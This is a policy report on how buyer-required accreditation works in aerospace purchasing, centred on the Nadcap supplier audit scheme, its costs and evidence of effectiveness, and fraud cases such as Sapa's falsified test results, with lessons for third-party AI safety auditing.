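# Buyer-required accreditation and AI safety assurance: what aerospace and government purchasing show

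## What does it mean to tie accreditation to purchasing?

Heat treating is the controlled heating and cooling of metal to change its hardness or strength. Many aircraft parts are heat treated, often at specialist shops. Before such a shop can sell to a large aircraft maker, it generally has to pass an audit under Nadcap, the National Aerospace and Defense Contractors Accreditation Program. This requirement comes from the aircraft makers rather than a statute, and they also helped write the audit. According to Boeing's *Nadcap Accreditation*, a set of answers that Nadcap supplied for Boeing's suppliers, committees of large manufacturers, government representatives and suppliers set the criteria by consensus, and committee members from the industry vote on whether each shop passes.

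Auditors have to examine how the shop works because inspecting the finished parts can't always show whether they were made properly. If a furnace runs too hot or a quench comes too late, a part can have the right appearance and dimensions but be too brittle to fly, and testing its strength directly would often mean breaking it. Engineers call a step a special process when inspection of the finished part cannot fully verify the result. Each prime (a large manufacturer that buys parts and processes from many smaller suppliers) could send its own people to audit the shop, but a shared audit saves the primes from duplicating that work and the shop from hosting one audit after another against slightly different checklists.

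In buyer-required accreditation, a group of buyers, or one very large buyer, accepts a single assessment and buys only from suppliers that have passed it. Governments have tried versions of this in their own purchasing, and could in principle do the same when they buy AI systems. Judging whether that would work requires studying the records of older schemes, whose owners use some ordinary words in conflicting ways.

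### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a stated requirement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), provides the standard vocabulary and sorts assessments by the assessor's stake in the result. In a first-party assessment, the organisation that provides the product checks it, as when a heat treater audits its own furnaces. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, typically a purchaser or a body that represents purchasers. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest.

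In ISO's scheme, whether an assessment is first-, second- or third-party depends on whom the assessor acts for and who controls the assessor, so hiring an outside firm does not by itself make an assessment third-party. A consultant who carries out a company's internal audits under the company's control is doing first-party work. An outside firm that audits suppliers for a purchaser, under the purchaser's control, is doing second-party work. Second parties include central government procurement organisations, so a government that sent its own contractors to examine an AI developer before buying would be a second party.

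Nadcap fits these categories awkwardly. The Performance Review Institute, which administers the scheme, assigns independent contractors to do each audit. But the industry has the final vote, and Boeing cites this when it contrasts the scheme with "traditional third party programs". By the test of user interest, Nadcap looks mostly second-party, although suppliers also sit on the committees. The classification matters because an aircraft maker has a strong reason to want faults found, since its name is on the aircraft, but also a reason to keep parts coming, since it has a production schedule to meet.

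### Two meanings of "accreditation"

This report uses two terms because "accreditation" has two meanings. Supplier accreditation is the approval of a supplier's process or product, as when Nadcap approves a heat treater's process. Assessor accreditation is the meaning used in international standards, where an authoritative body attests that an assessor, such as a testing laboratory or a certification firm, is competent to assess others.

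ISO calls a supplier's statement about itself a declaration, and a third party's statement about a product or process a certification. It has no corresponding term for a second party's approval. To the extent that Nadcap is a second-party scheme, there is no ISO term for what it calls accreditation.

Assessor accreditation adds a link to a chain that runs from the standard to the buyer. The standard states the requirement. A scheme owner turns it into a working programme, which fixes what an assessor will examine, against which requirements and by what method. An accreditation body checks that the assessors are competent. The assessor examines the supplier and records each nonconformance, a failure to meet one of the criteria. Once the supplier has dealt with these, it goes on a list of approved suppliers, and the buyer consults the list before placing an order. Four international standards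 govern the middle of the chain:

- ISO/IEC 17011 sets requirements for accreditation bodies, the organisations that approve assessors.
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to firms that audit and certify management systems, meaning a company's procedures for controlling quality, security and the like.
- ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing and calibration laboratories.
- ISO/IEC 17065 applies to firms that certify products, processes and services.

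All four concern the people who do the checking, and none sets technical requirements such as a furnace's temperature. A laboratory's accreditation shows that it is competent but does not guarantee any particular result. The chain has no ultimate authority at its end. An accreditation body may get its standing from government, but ISO also allows it to come from contracts, scheme owners or simply market acceptance. A scheme owner can be a public authority, a trade association or the assessing body itself.

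Nadcap has a shorter chain. Its committees vote on suppliers, set the technical criteria for auditors, and advise on hiring and training them. The buyers and other committee members therefore do much of the work that an accreditation body would otherwise do. Whether this produces better auditors than an outside accreditation body would is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between a trade with many experienced metallurgists and a young field like AI assurance (evidence from assessment or testing that an AI system or its developer meets stated safety requirements).

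### What the buyer's requirement adds

A purchase contract can turn a voluntary standard into a condition of sale without any new law. For example, a prime contractor's terms may state that only approved shops can heat-treat its parts. A certificate alone has little force, since, as ISO notes, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

The condition can also apply beyond the prime's direct suppliers. A heat treater, for example, may work for a firm that machines landing-gear parts and have no contract with the aircraft maker. A flow-down clause obliges the machining firm to impose the same condition on its own suppliers. The prime depends on the firms in between to pass the condition along and check that their suppliers comply.

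An accreditation requirement puts more pressure on suppliers when more buyers impose it. If only one aircraft maker in ten requires the audit, a shop that dislikes it can sell to the other nine, but if all ten require it, the shop must pass or leave the aircraft business. Agreement among the buyers therefore matters about as much as the content of the checklist. Relying on that agreement is also a weakness, because buyers who made a rule can usually waive it, and they will be most tempted to do so when parts are short and only the failing supplier has capacity.

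A regulator's licence, by contrast, is required by law whoever the customer is. An airline breaks the law if it carries passengers without an operating certificate from an aviation authority. A heat treater without Nadcap approval breaks no law and can still harden tools or car parts for customers who do not ask for it. The distinction is less clear when the buyer is a government, because its purchasing rules are often regulations themselves. A purchasing condition still binds only firms that want to sell to the government, so a developer with enough other customers can refuse it.

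Consumer labels are voluntary, like purchasing schemes, but they lack a concentrated buyer. Millions of shoppers see the Fairtrade mark on packets of coffee, but each may ignore it, and few could say what the assessor examined. An aircraft maker employs specialists who helped draft the accreditation criteria and can interpret the findings. A heat treater can lose most of its trade if an aircraft maker refuses to buy from it, whereas a coffee company loses the sale of one packet when a shopper is indifferent to its label.

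A company's promise about itself is even weaker, however sincere, because the company chooses the test, grades its own results and decides what happens if it fails. Companies can pool such promises in an industry body. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Such a body would improve on each firm grading itself, but it would originate with the sellers, whereas Nadcap's criteria are backed by customers who can refuse to buy.

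### Why the question has reached AI

AI developers are under pressure to hire outside auditors, but the United States has no national rule on who may audit them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Under the accord, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether a developer's safety controls work. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), by another auditor, makes a similar complaint and argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them with poor work. Both writers come from firms that sell audits, and Desai's already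 offers accredited AI assurance, so they would probably gain from entry requirements, but the gap they describe is real. If a developer controls its auditor, the work may not count as third-party in ISO's sense. Some states have begun to fill the gap by law. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for such laws, lists a 2026 Illinois act that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers and a Virginia measure that orders a study of auditor licensing. It also lists two California measures, one to create a registry of AI auditors and bar unregistered ones from the work, and the other to convene working groups on standards for auditors. These measures move towards licensing. A purchasing requirement would be another way to control who may audit, but it would also require deciding whose audits count.

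### Three ways a scheme can fail

A buyer may learn very little from a scheme even if it has a standard, accredited assessors and a list of approved suppliers. One cause is auditor capture, in which an assessor's findings shift to favour the party assessed. Desai gives the example of a firm that issues a favourable report on safety controls it helped to design. Capture can happen without outright corruption. ISO distinguishes independence (freedom from another organisation's control) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). An assessor with no ownership tie to a supplier can be independent but lose its impartiality if next year's fee depends on keeping that supplier content.

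Standard drift is a change over time in what a standard requires, or a growing gap between the standard and the risk that prompted it. The gap is growing in AI, where frontier systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Even a perfectly honest auditor doesn't solve this problem, because a thorough audit can rely on outdated questions.

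Enforcement can also be weak, meaning that a company faces no serious consequences when an assessor finds a problem or the company misses an obligation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories of the White House accord agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the hiring deadline and wait indefinitely for a report.

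A failed scheme may be worse than none. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly constructed third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A supplier can cite its certificate in its defense after an accident, and a buyer may stop checking a supplier that has one. The three failures call for different remedies and leave different evidence. If assessors have been captured, their findings should vary with who chose or paid them. Evidence of drift would be in the standard's revision history and in accidents at suppliers who had passed. Enforcement can be judged by how many suppliers lose approval and what happens to their orders afterwards. The hardest evidence to obtain is the number of escapes, the defective products that reach a customer, because a scheme's own files record what its auditors found and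 contain little about what they missed.

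## How does the aerospace scheme work?

Nadcap began as a way to save money on audits. Before 1990 each aircraft or engine maker checked its suppliers against its own quality requirements, so a shop that heat-treated parts for both Rolls-Royce and Airbus could expect at least two audits. According to Machinery's *Nadcap turns twenty*, a 2010 trade-magazine history, the shop could expect more if it offered other special processes or if a customer considered it a high risk. Richard Freeman, an engineer who worked for suppliers before he joined the Performance Review Institute (PRI), described the old audits as "pretty much identical" apart from a few points that Rolls-Royce, GE or Safran might raise. The trade news site 3D Printing Industry reported his remarks from a 2025 conference.

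In November 1989, a conference of US government and industry representatives recommended that the industry agree on a common solution. In July 1990, the Society of Automotive Engineers, now SAE International, founded PRI as a non-profit to run one. It published the first rulebook, *National Aerospace and Defense Contractors Accreditation Program (NADCAP) Program Operation* (1990), the same month. The 50-page document already covered committees, field staff, audits and continuing surveillance of suppliers. According to Mobility Engineering's *Nadcap at 35* (2025), the founders were a small group of manufacturers.

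This origin gave the scheme some advantages. The founding primes had their own specifications and audit requirements, and each was already paying for audits. They had to agree on a common set of questions, but nobody had to write the questions from scratch or persuade the primes that audits were worth the money.

The scheme reduced duplicate audits but did not eliminate them. Machinery cites surveys in which accredited suppliers reported 40% fewer audits on average, and one prime reported saving between $1 million and $5 million a year. Some suppliers still complained of duplication, and in 2006 the council that oversees Nadcap responded with an open letter. The council wrote that only 6.4% of surveyed suppliers had seen no reduction, and it urged suppliers to contact any customer that scheduled a redundant audit. The primes kept the right to send their own auditors, and a customer still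 carries out its own initial approval of a new supplier.

### How a buyer writes the requirement

Nadcap's members, called subscribers, are mostly primes, and each decides which processes its suppliers must have accredited. Airbus phased in its requirement over five years. Airbus (2024) lists heat treating, composite manufacturing and nondestructive testing (looking for flaws without damaging the part) as mandatory since 2004. Chemical processing, electronics and the testing of metallic materials followed in 2005, and the testing of non-metallic materials in 2009.

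The same document is mainly a long table that matches Airbus's specifications to Nadcap's categories. A drawing for a part typically cites a specification, which the supplier can look up in the table to find which accreditation the work needs. Airbus offers the table for information only, so the binding obligation has to come from the purchase contract and the documents it refers to.

Those contracts also extend the requirement down the supply chain. GKN Aerospace makes aircraft structures and engine parts and buys work from smaller firms. GKN Aerospace's *Airbus Commercial*, which sets out its terms for Airbus programmes, lets suppliers subcontract only to sources on Airbus's own approved list. Suppliers and subcontractors that carry out special processes under Nadcap must follow Airbus's guidance. A small plating shop two steps away from Airbus therefore needs both the accreditation and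 a place on Airbus's list.

An accreditation category can exist for some time before most buyers require it. Nadcap already accredits additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, and several subscribers have made this accreditation mandatory. 3D Printing Industry reports that others were still working out their mandates with their supplier-quality staff. Freeman advised suppliers to consider applying even if a customer had only encouraged it.

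### One audit from start to finish

The process usually starts when a customer tells a supplier that it needs accreditation, although some suppliers apply without being asked. The supplier contacts PRI and may fill in a questionnaire to establish which checklists apply. It can read all the audit criteria before the audit on eAuditNet, PRI's online system. Additive manufacturers also need certification to AS9100, the aerospace industry's general quality-management standard, before they apply.

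The supplier then audits itself against the same checklist. *The Role of Nadcap* (Hafeez, 2009) quotes a Boeing employee's estimate that an hour of preparation saves more than five hours of work after the audit. Hafeez, who was an executive at PRI, advises suppliers to be demanding with themselves at this stage. Many evidently are not, since Quality Magazine lists problems with the self-audit among the most common findings in nondestructive testing, along with problems in calibration procedures.

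PRI schedules the visit and assigns the auditor, so the supplier does not choose its examiner. Auditors typically have some 30 years' experience in their field, and the entry requirements vary by process. Boeing gives the example of nondestructive testing, where a candidate might need the highest professional grade, Level III, in four methods. Auditors may explain what a good corrective action generally looks like, but they may not help the supplier write one, so that they do not later judge their own advice.

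A visit lasts two to five days, depending on the number of processes and checklists. In nondestructive testing, it begins with an opening meeting and usually a short tour. The auditor then reviews contracts, training and examination records, written procedures and calibration certificates. The auditor spends most of the remaining time on the shop floor, inspecting equipment and materials and watching technicians carry out routine control checks. The auditor reports any nonconformances at the end of each day so that there are few surprises at the exit meeting.

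The auditor also follows real jobs through the shop, from the purchase order and drawing to the final acceptance of the part. For each job, the auditor compares the customer's order with the shop's instructions to the technician, and then with what the technician does. An audit of nondestructive testing requires three such jobs, and an audit of additive manufacturing requires two over a three-day visit. Following jobs can expose faults that a document review or machine inspection would miss, such as a customer's special instruction that never reached the technician.

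But suppliers know the date of the visit and can arrange what the auditor will see. Hafeez recommends checking that enough parts will be available for demonstrations and assigning a knowledgeable escort to stay with the auditor throughout. According to Quality Magazine, the auditor should see the job done exactly as if no auditor were there. But a technician may well take more care than usual when observed. Announced visits are also poorly suited to catching a shop that sets out to deceive.

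### What a criterion looks like

General quality-management audits check whether a company has a system for keeping its measuring instruments accurate. A firm can pass with a sensible procedure, a calibration schedule and records showing it kept to the schedule. Nadcap's questions cover some of the same topics, but are about the particular instruments used in the process being audited.

One question in the checklist for nondestructive testing concerns whether the supplier's procedure specifies how many points to check on each instrument, over what range and to what accuracy. The auditor must mark it yes or no. Quality Magazine works through the answer for a light meter, which inspectors use to confirm that they have enough light to see a flaw. To get a "yes", the procedure has to state that:

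- the meter is digital;
- calibration takes place every six or twelve months, depending on the inspection method;
- the calibration is traceable to a national standard;
- it covers at least three points across the range;
- the readings are accurate to within 5%.

Another checklist question concerns the ultraviolet lamps used to find cracks. In one common method, an inspector coats a part with fluorescent dye, which seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. If the lamp has the wrong wavelength, a crack may not show up. The checklist requires evidence from the manufacturer that an LED lamp's output peaks at 365 nanometres, give or take five. A supplier can fail because its written procedure omits this requirement or because it has no manufacturer's evidence for the lamp it uses. A shop with a good lamp can therefore receive a nonconformance over a missing document.

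Some criteria leave more to judgement. One requires the supplier to control temperature and humidity well enough to prevent harm to the equipment or the image, within limits set by the equipment's manufacturer or the subscriber. Others test skill. In digital radiography, which replaces X-ray film with an electronic detector, auditors often find that the technician cannot carry out a control check correctly in front of them. Quality Magazine partly blames the procedures, which some suppliers write more like an encyclopedia than a set of instructions. A review of documents alone could easily miss this problem, since such a procedure may contain every required item.

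The shared checklist does not cover everything the customers want. PRI's *Scope Of Accreditation* (2025), a certificate for nondestructive testing published by the French metals company Aubert & Duval, lists the common criteria and then supplements for 13 customers, including Boeing, GE, Rolls-Royce, Safran, Pratt & Whitney and two parts of Airbus. Before Nadcap, a company with that many customers could have faced up to 13 separate audits. The supplements let each prime keep requirements that the others would not agree to, so the primes could share an audit without first harmonising all their specifications.

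### After the auditor leaves

The auditor submits the report through eAuditNet, grading each nonconformance major or minor. For each one, the supplier must give the root cause, its immediate fix and what it has changed to stop the fault recurring. Where relevant, it must also assess whether the fault affected parts. If a technician used an uncalibrated meter, for example, recalibrating it would be the immediate fix, but the supplier would also have to find out why nobody noticed that the calibration was overdue and whether parts inspected in the meantime need reinspecting.

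A PRI staff engineer reviews the replies and can send them back until they are satisfactory. At an initial audit, the supplier must provide evidence that it has made the corrections for every finding. At later audits, Boeing explains, PRI requires this evidence only for major findings, but the next auditor checks all the corrections. The task group, Nadcap's committee for a particular process, can order a follow-up audit if the findings suggest a systemic problem or if a major finding may have affected products.

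When the staff engineer is satisfied, the complete file goes to the task group, which makes the decision in the third and final stage of the review. Its members work for companies that may be buying the parts. They can raise concerns specific to their own companies and send the file back for more information. They rely on the auditor's written account, so although they can spot a weak root-cause analysis, they are unlikely to notice a fault that the auditor missed or left out.

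An approved supplier receives a certificate and an entry on the Qualified Manufacturers List, a searchable public register on eAuditNet. The certificate directs readers to the register. For example, PRI's *Scope of Accreditation* for NIAR, an aviation research institute in Wichita, Kansas, gives an expiry date of 31 August 2028 but adds that the current date and scope are online. A buyer who relies on a paper copy could miss a change in either.

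### Who holds which power

Suppliers pay for the audits and become eligible to vote on the criteria after attending two Nadcap meetings. The meetings take place three times a year in cities such as Madrid, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Any supplier can in principle earn a vote, but attending requires travel and staff time, which is probably easier for large suppliers to manage than for a family-owned plating shop.

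PRI controls who audits, but the industry holds the final vote on accreditation. Published accounts differ on whether suppliers take part in that vote. Hafeez says primes and suppliers decide together, and presents this as a way for the primes to remain accountable. Machinery describes the deciding body as subscribing primes, and Quality Magazine also says the subscribers carry out the final review. Suppliers may have had a larger role in the past, or Hafeez may have been describing the task group's membership in general. Giving the decision to the primes alone would at least avoid asking suppliers to vote on their competitors.

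The primes also hold many of the leading positions. In 2009 the chair of the nondestructive testing group came from GE and the vice-chair from Rolls-Royce. In 2010 a GE manager led the Nadcap Management Council, and PRI issues certificates in the council's name. GE currently chairs the additive manufacturing group. SAE International is PRI's sole voting member. According to Siviq's *Performance Review Institute Inc*, a summary of PRI's 2024 tax filing, SAE can appoint up to 14 directors, while the other classes of members elect one. SAE also publishes many of the standards that the task groups draw their questions from.

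Nadcap adds a process when its customers ask for it. In 2010 the council approved a task group for conventional machining, such as drilling and milling, after requests from 17 customers, including GE, which already had an internal system for checking suppliers that did critical machining. A task group's members draft criteria and vote on them, and PRI may run a test audit before publication. It did so in March 2026 at a Belgian supplier that makes parts by fusing plastic powder with a laser. Suppliers also get some notice before new criteria take effect. The revised checklist for metal powder machines was published in April 2025 and took effect in August. Checklist questions cannot go beyond published specifications, which limits how strict a task group can make them.

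Government takes part in the scheme as a customer. An Air Force maintenance wing at Hill Air Force Base in Utah was one of the 17 customers that asked for the machining audits. AIN's *Eight join Nadcap audit group firms* (2006) reports that government agencies and contractors joined that year, bringing the number of subscribers to 32.

### How suppliers earn longer intervals

A first accreditation lasts 12 months. Suppliers with good records can then qualify for "merit" status, which extends the interval between audits to 18 and later 24 months. Thermal Processing, a trade magazine for heat treaters, sets out the main conditions:

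| Condition | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Track record | At least the second reaccreditation audit | Two previous accreditations in a row of at least 18 months each |
| Major nonconformances | No more than half the number that would fail the audit | None |
| Late replies to findings | No more than 14 days in total | No more than 7 days in total |

For the 18-month interval, a supplier's total nonconformances must also be no more than 60% of the failing number. A supplier is ineligible if an earlier correction did not last, if PRI had to make an extra visit to verify corrections, or if the task group has recently issued the most serious kind of product warning. The task group can add its own conditions.

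Under these rules, a new supplier needs at least five years from its first audit to qualify for the longest interval, 24 months. Its first two accreditations last 12 months each, and the next two last 18 months each.

Most suppliers that stay in the scheme seem to gain merit. Hafeez reports that in 2009 the share of accredited nondestructive testing suppliers with merit was 86% in the Americas, 81% in Europe and 89% in Asia, all above the scheme's target. Merit gives suppliers a reason to reply on time and to make corrections that last. It also means the auditor comes less often, and the columnist in Thermal Processing has seen suppliers grow lax between audits, especially when audits are two years apart. The columnist advises them to behave as if an auditor were coming every 12 months.

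### Scale and cost

In 2025 PRI carried out 6,140 Nadcap audits in 53 countries, using about 350 contracted auditors. About 4,600 suppliers held accreditation across 26 process categories. The scheme had 65 subscribers, including nearly all the large aerospace and defence manufacturers. In 2010 it had just over 50 subscribers, 15 categories and just over 4,000 audits a year.

There are more audits than suppliers because many suppliers hold several accreditations. In 2010, 317 British companies held 976 accreditations, about three each, and had just over 500 audits a year. Each accreditation was therefore audited roughly every two years, which fits with most suppliers being on merit.

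The 2025 figures give an average of between 17 and 18 audits per auditor. At two to five days each, that is about 35 to 88 days a year on suppliers' premises, so the work is probably part-time for many auditors. Spread evenly over 26 categories, the 350 auditors would come to only 13 or 14 per category. Some can cover more than one, but a welding expert cannot simply switch to auditing circuit boards. This global, buyer-run scheme therefore depends on a few hundred specialists, most of whom worked in the industry for decades before becoming auditors.

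The only itemised prices available come from an old, undated Boeing list, which gives fees from $4,850 for a two-day audit to $7,150 for five days, including the auditor's travel. The list comes from a time when all Nadcap's auditors spoke English and its meetings were quarterly.

PRI's programmes brought in $67.8 million in 2024, according to Siviq. Dividing this by the 6,140 audits of 2025 gives a rough estimate of about $11,000 per audit. The years do not match, and the revenue includes PRI's other businesses, such as a scheme for medical suppliers, so the average Nadcap fee is probably lower. ProPublica's *Performance Review Institute Inc* lists $29.5 million of programme revenue for 2011, and a similar calculation using the 4,000 audits reported in 2010 gives at most $7,400 per audit.

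At $11,000 an audit, a shop with three accreditations would pay $33,000 a year at first and half that once all three were on the 24-month interval. Staff time for preparation and replies is extra. PRI loses audit fees whenever a supplier earns a longer interval. It received no donations in 2023, and ProPublica reports that 97% of its revenue came from programme services.

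## Does accreditation improve quality and catch fraud?

Most of the published evidence that Nadcap improves quality comes from PRI, which earns nearly all its income from its programmes. PRI surveyed accredited suppliers in June 2010 and received 1,151 responses. Machinery reports that 44% of respondents had reduced their escape rates, 41% their rework and 35% their scrap.

These figures count suppliers, so they don't measure how far escapes fell. A shop that went from ten escapes to nine counts the same as one that went from ten to none. The figures also depend on what suppliers know. A supplier normally learns of an escape when a customer finds the defect and complains, and with special processes that could take years. The survey had no comparison group, and shops without accreditation may have improved over the same period. Shops that failed the audit or gave up on it were not among the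 respondents.

A later survey was more favorable, with 85% of more than 1,500 accredited suppliers saying in 2011 that they felt Nadcap had improved their quality, according to Foundry Trade Journal. This is probably the survey PRI announced in February 2012. Quality Digest shows that its question began "Do you agree that quality has improved because of your Nadcap", and people tend to agree with questions phrased that way. PRI also polled 198 aerospace workers in 2010, and 69% believed that Nadcap contributed to the industry's safety record, but this poll measured opinion.

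The less favorable answers are probably more reliable. In 2011, only 43% of suppliers said they never or rarely had trouble with how primes passed requirements down to them, and only 41% said the same about lower tiers, though both figures had risen since 2009.

Accredited suppliers report fewer customer audits, which is evidence of lower costs but has no clear implication for safety. Fewer audits could even reduce safety, since a dozen customers' auditors have more chances to notice a fault than one shared auditor does. The shared auditor may be more expert than any of the dozen, but we can't tell from the number of audits which effect is larger.

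PRI has also compared suppliers that have merit status, which earns them longer intervals between audits, with those that don't. Dat (2010), in *Nadcap News*, a trade-magazine column, reports that merit suppliers typically receive about a third as many major nonconformances as other suppliers and half as many nonconformances in total. But suppliers earn merit status by having few nonconformances, so this result was nearly guaranteed if PRI counted the audits that earned them the status. If PRI counted only later audits, the comparison would show that good audit results tend to persist. In either case, it doesn't show that merit suppliers ship fewer defective parts.

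### Companies with and without a certificate

Better-designed research exists on ISO 9001, the general quality-management standard that AS9100 builds on. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies. It matched companies that adopted the standard with non-adopters that had a similar estimated likelihood of adopting it, based on their recorded characteristics. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. In the working-paper version, surviving adopters also grew faster in sales, employment and payroll.

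Matching removes only the differences that appear in the data. Only about 0.6% of firms adopted the standard in a given year, and those firms may have had better managers or a big new customer in prospect. The certificate may also have helped them because buyers asked for it. In PRI's 2010 survey of accredited aerospace suppliers, 54% said they had increased their sales or found it easier to win business, a larger share than said they had reduced their escapes. Because a certificate can bring in business whether or not the product improves, survival and sales growth cannot show whether quality improved.

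A similar study of Nadcap would be difficult because the primes require accreditation, which leaves few comparable aerospace suppliers without it. But Airbus phased in its mandate process by process, so it could in principle check whether escapes fell sooner in the processes it covered first. This comparison would be imperfect, since Airbus may have started with the processes that worried it most, but it would measure defects instead of opinions or audit scores.

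### What government inspectors found

The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, has twice examined how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft production. The Inspector General's *Assessment of FAA's Risk-Based System for Overseeing Aircraft Manufacturers' Suppliers* (2008) describes an aviation consultancy's audits of 21 suppliers that made key parts for major manufacturers. The FAA had not inspected any of these suppliers in the previous two years. The consultants found discrepancies at 20 of the 21.

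Two thirds of the suppliers had poor control over their own suppliers, and 43% had deficiencies in tool calibration. At one company, about 94% of the tools were overdue for calibration. At another, a worker measured a length of wire against a piece of paper taped to the work surface. The consultants also found weld records that the operator had not properly approved. The operator then signed them on the spot without doing the inspections.

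The report never mentions Nadcap or records which suppliers held its accreditation, so the "20 of 21" figure is not evidence that Nadcap works or that it fails. Many of the faults were also outside special processes, and the sample left out recently inspected suppliers, which may have made the industry look worse than it was.

The report also found that 14 of the 21 suppliers did not regularly visit their own suppliers, relying instead on mailed questionnaires or certificates such as ISO 9001. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General argued that reviewing records alone would not have revealed the problems its consultants saw, which supports Nadcap's practice of sending someone to the shop floor.

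One of the audited companies, which made the panels above passengers' seats, ranked its suppliers by how many of their parts it rejected on arrival and visited only the ten worst. Chance strongly affects which suppliers this method selects for audit. But similar counts from the primes, matched to Nadcap results, would show whether shops that do well in audits also deliver better parts. The counts would still miss flaws that can't be detected on arrival.

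The second report is the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), published nine months after a door plug (a panel that fills an unused exit) blew out of a Boeing 737 in flight. It examines the FAA's own audits and, like the first, does not assess Nadcap or any other third-party accreditation. The FAA carried out more than 300 audits at Boeing and its suppliers over three years, against a required minimum of 54, but the production problems persisted.

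FAA inspectors largely chose what to audit based on their own experience and what was happening on the factory floor that day. They seldom made unscheduled visits or audited work outside the first weekday shift, and inspectors told the Inspector General that Boeing could change its task schedules without notice. Nadcap's common checklists would leave less of the choice of what to audit to individual inspectors, but Nadcap also announces its visits.

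The FAA was also lenient about root causes. Its inspectors recorded 107 nonconformances in inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classed only three as systemic. When they classed a fault as isolated, Boeing did not have to look for its root cause. One fault classed as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. Nadcap, by contrast, requires suppliers to give a root cause for every nonconformance.

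The 2024 report also compares the seven sections that Boeing assembles into the 787 fuselage. Only one had a complete first article inspection, in which a manufacturer checks a part from the first production run against all the design requirements to show that its process can make the part correctly. That section was also the only one without reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not carry out its first inspection of this kind until the 534th section it made. Seven sections are too few to prove much, and a capable supplier is more likely both to pass the inspection and to make good parts afterwards. Still, the inspection compared the actual product with its design, and neither Boeing nor the FAA acted on the warning from missing or failed results. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General puts the losses from rework on the 787 at more than $5.8 billion.

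### Nineteen years of false test results

The suppliers in these reports were mostly careless or disorganised, but Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon, deliberately deceived its customers from 1996 to 2015. It made extrusions, which are lengths of metal pushed through a shaped die, and had to certify their strength. A laboratory tests strength by slowly pulling a sample until it breaks and recording the force at each stage. If the sample falls short of the required strength, the company must retest the metal or scrap it.

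In the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019), Sapa's parent company admitted to two overlapping schemes to alter results. In the first, a plant manager and his staff changed failing results by hand, for example by turning a 1 into a 7. The manager was colour-blind and sometimes used ink of a different colour from the original. In the second, main laboratory supervisor Dennis Balius and his technicians altered results on the computer. Balius had a set of written instructions for doing this, which he had first prepared for correcting typing errors. The two groups altered more than 6,000 results in total.

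According to the Department of Justice's *Former Supervisor at Portland, Oregon-Area Manufacturing Company Pleads Guilty*, Balius altered failing results when the shipping department asked him to rush an order, because on-time delivery helped employees earn bonuses. Sapa made about $1.8 million in profit from the orders it identified as affected.

Some of Sapa's metal went into joints on NASA's Taurus XL rocket that were designed to break apart on command and release the covering around the satellite. The covering failed to separate on the launches of two climate satellites, the Orbiting Carbon Observatory in 2009 and Glory in 2011. NASA blames Sapa's metal for both failures and puts the loss at more than $700 million. The falsification is not in dispute, but the Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results* notes that Sapa disputes NASA's account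 and that the settlement did not determine liability.

The loss of a rocket did not lead investigators straight to the supplier. The board that examined the Glory failure had no wreckage to study and, according to NASA's summary, had to rely on telemetry, simulations and tests of similar hardware. NASA's Inspector General subpoenaed Sapa in 2013. The company first produced black-and-white scans, which hid the different inks, and its lawyers noticed the handwritten changes only after the government asked for the originals in 2014. The computerised scheme continued during the investigation and was discovered in the summer of 2015.

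Earlier warnings had not stopped the falsification. An employee showed the altered forms to Balius, who was auditing the other plant and was already falsifying results himself. The same employee then told a quality manager, who replied that new software would soon stop the practice. In July 2014 a laboratory technician emailed the main plant's manager to report orders to fake tests. The plant manager asked the quality manager to speak to the technician, and the falsification continued.

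The public record does not establish which approvals Sapa held. The admitted facts do not mention any. An undated profile in Industry Today, written some time after Sapa bought the business in 2000, calls the company "ISO accredited" without naming a standard. A certificate published by Hydro, Sapa's successor, covers a Portland plant under ISO 9001, but it dates from after the fraud. Nadcap accredits laboratories for this kind of strength test, as a certificate from the Performance Review Institute shows, so the scheme could in principle have covered Sapa's laboratory. The case can therefore show how a supplier might deceive an auditor, but it is not a known Nadcap failure.

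### Titanium with forged papers

In the titanium case, the false information came from further up the supply chain. In 2024 the FAA began to investigate how titanium with forged papers had reached parts for Boeing and Airbus jets. A supplier had noticed small holes in the metal, apparently from corrosion. As with Sapa, physical evidence revealed the problem after the paperwork had been accepted.

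Public accounts do not establish which approvals each firm in the chain held, or whether any of them covered the point where the forgery entered. Nadcap accredits processes, so a shop could machine or heat-treat the metal exactly as required while working from a false certificate of origin. Some raw metals, such as aluminium ingot, have no corresponding Nadcap category, according to Boeing's *Verifying Approved Metallic Raw Materials* (2025), a training document for suppliers. For ingot from outside the United States, the purchaser has to check the source by reviewing the mill's certificate of conformity. A competent forgery could pass that check unless the purchaser also contacted the mill or tested the metal. The case led to new audit criteria, but a criterion that requires only a certificate on file would have the same weakness.

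### Why a scheduled audit can miss false data

An auditor typically compares the order with the specification, the specification with the test record, and the test record with the certificate. This catches mistakes, because they tend to leave documents that disagree, but it can miss fraud, because a fraudster makes the documents agree. After Balius changed a result in the computer, the system could print a certificate that matched the record.

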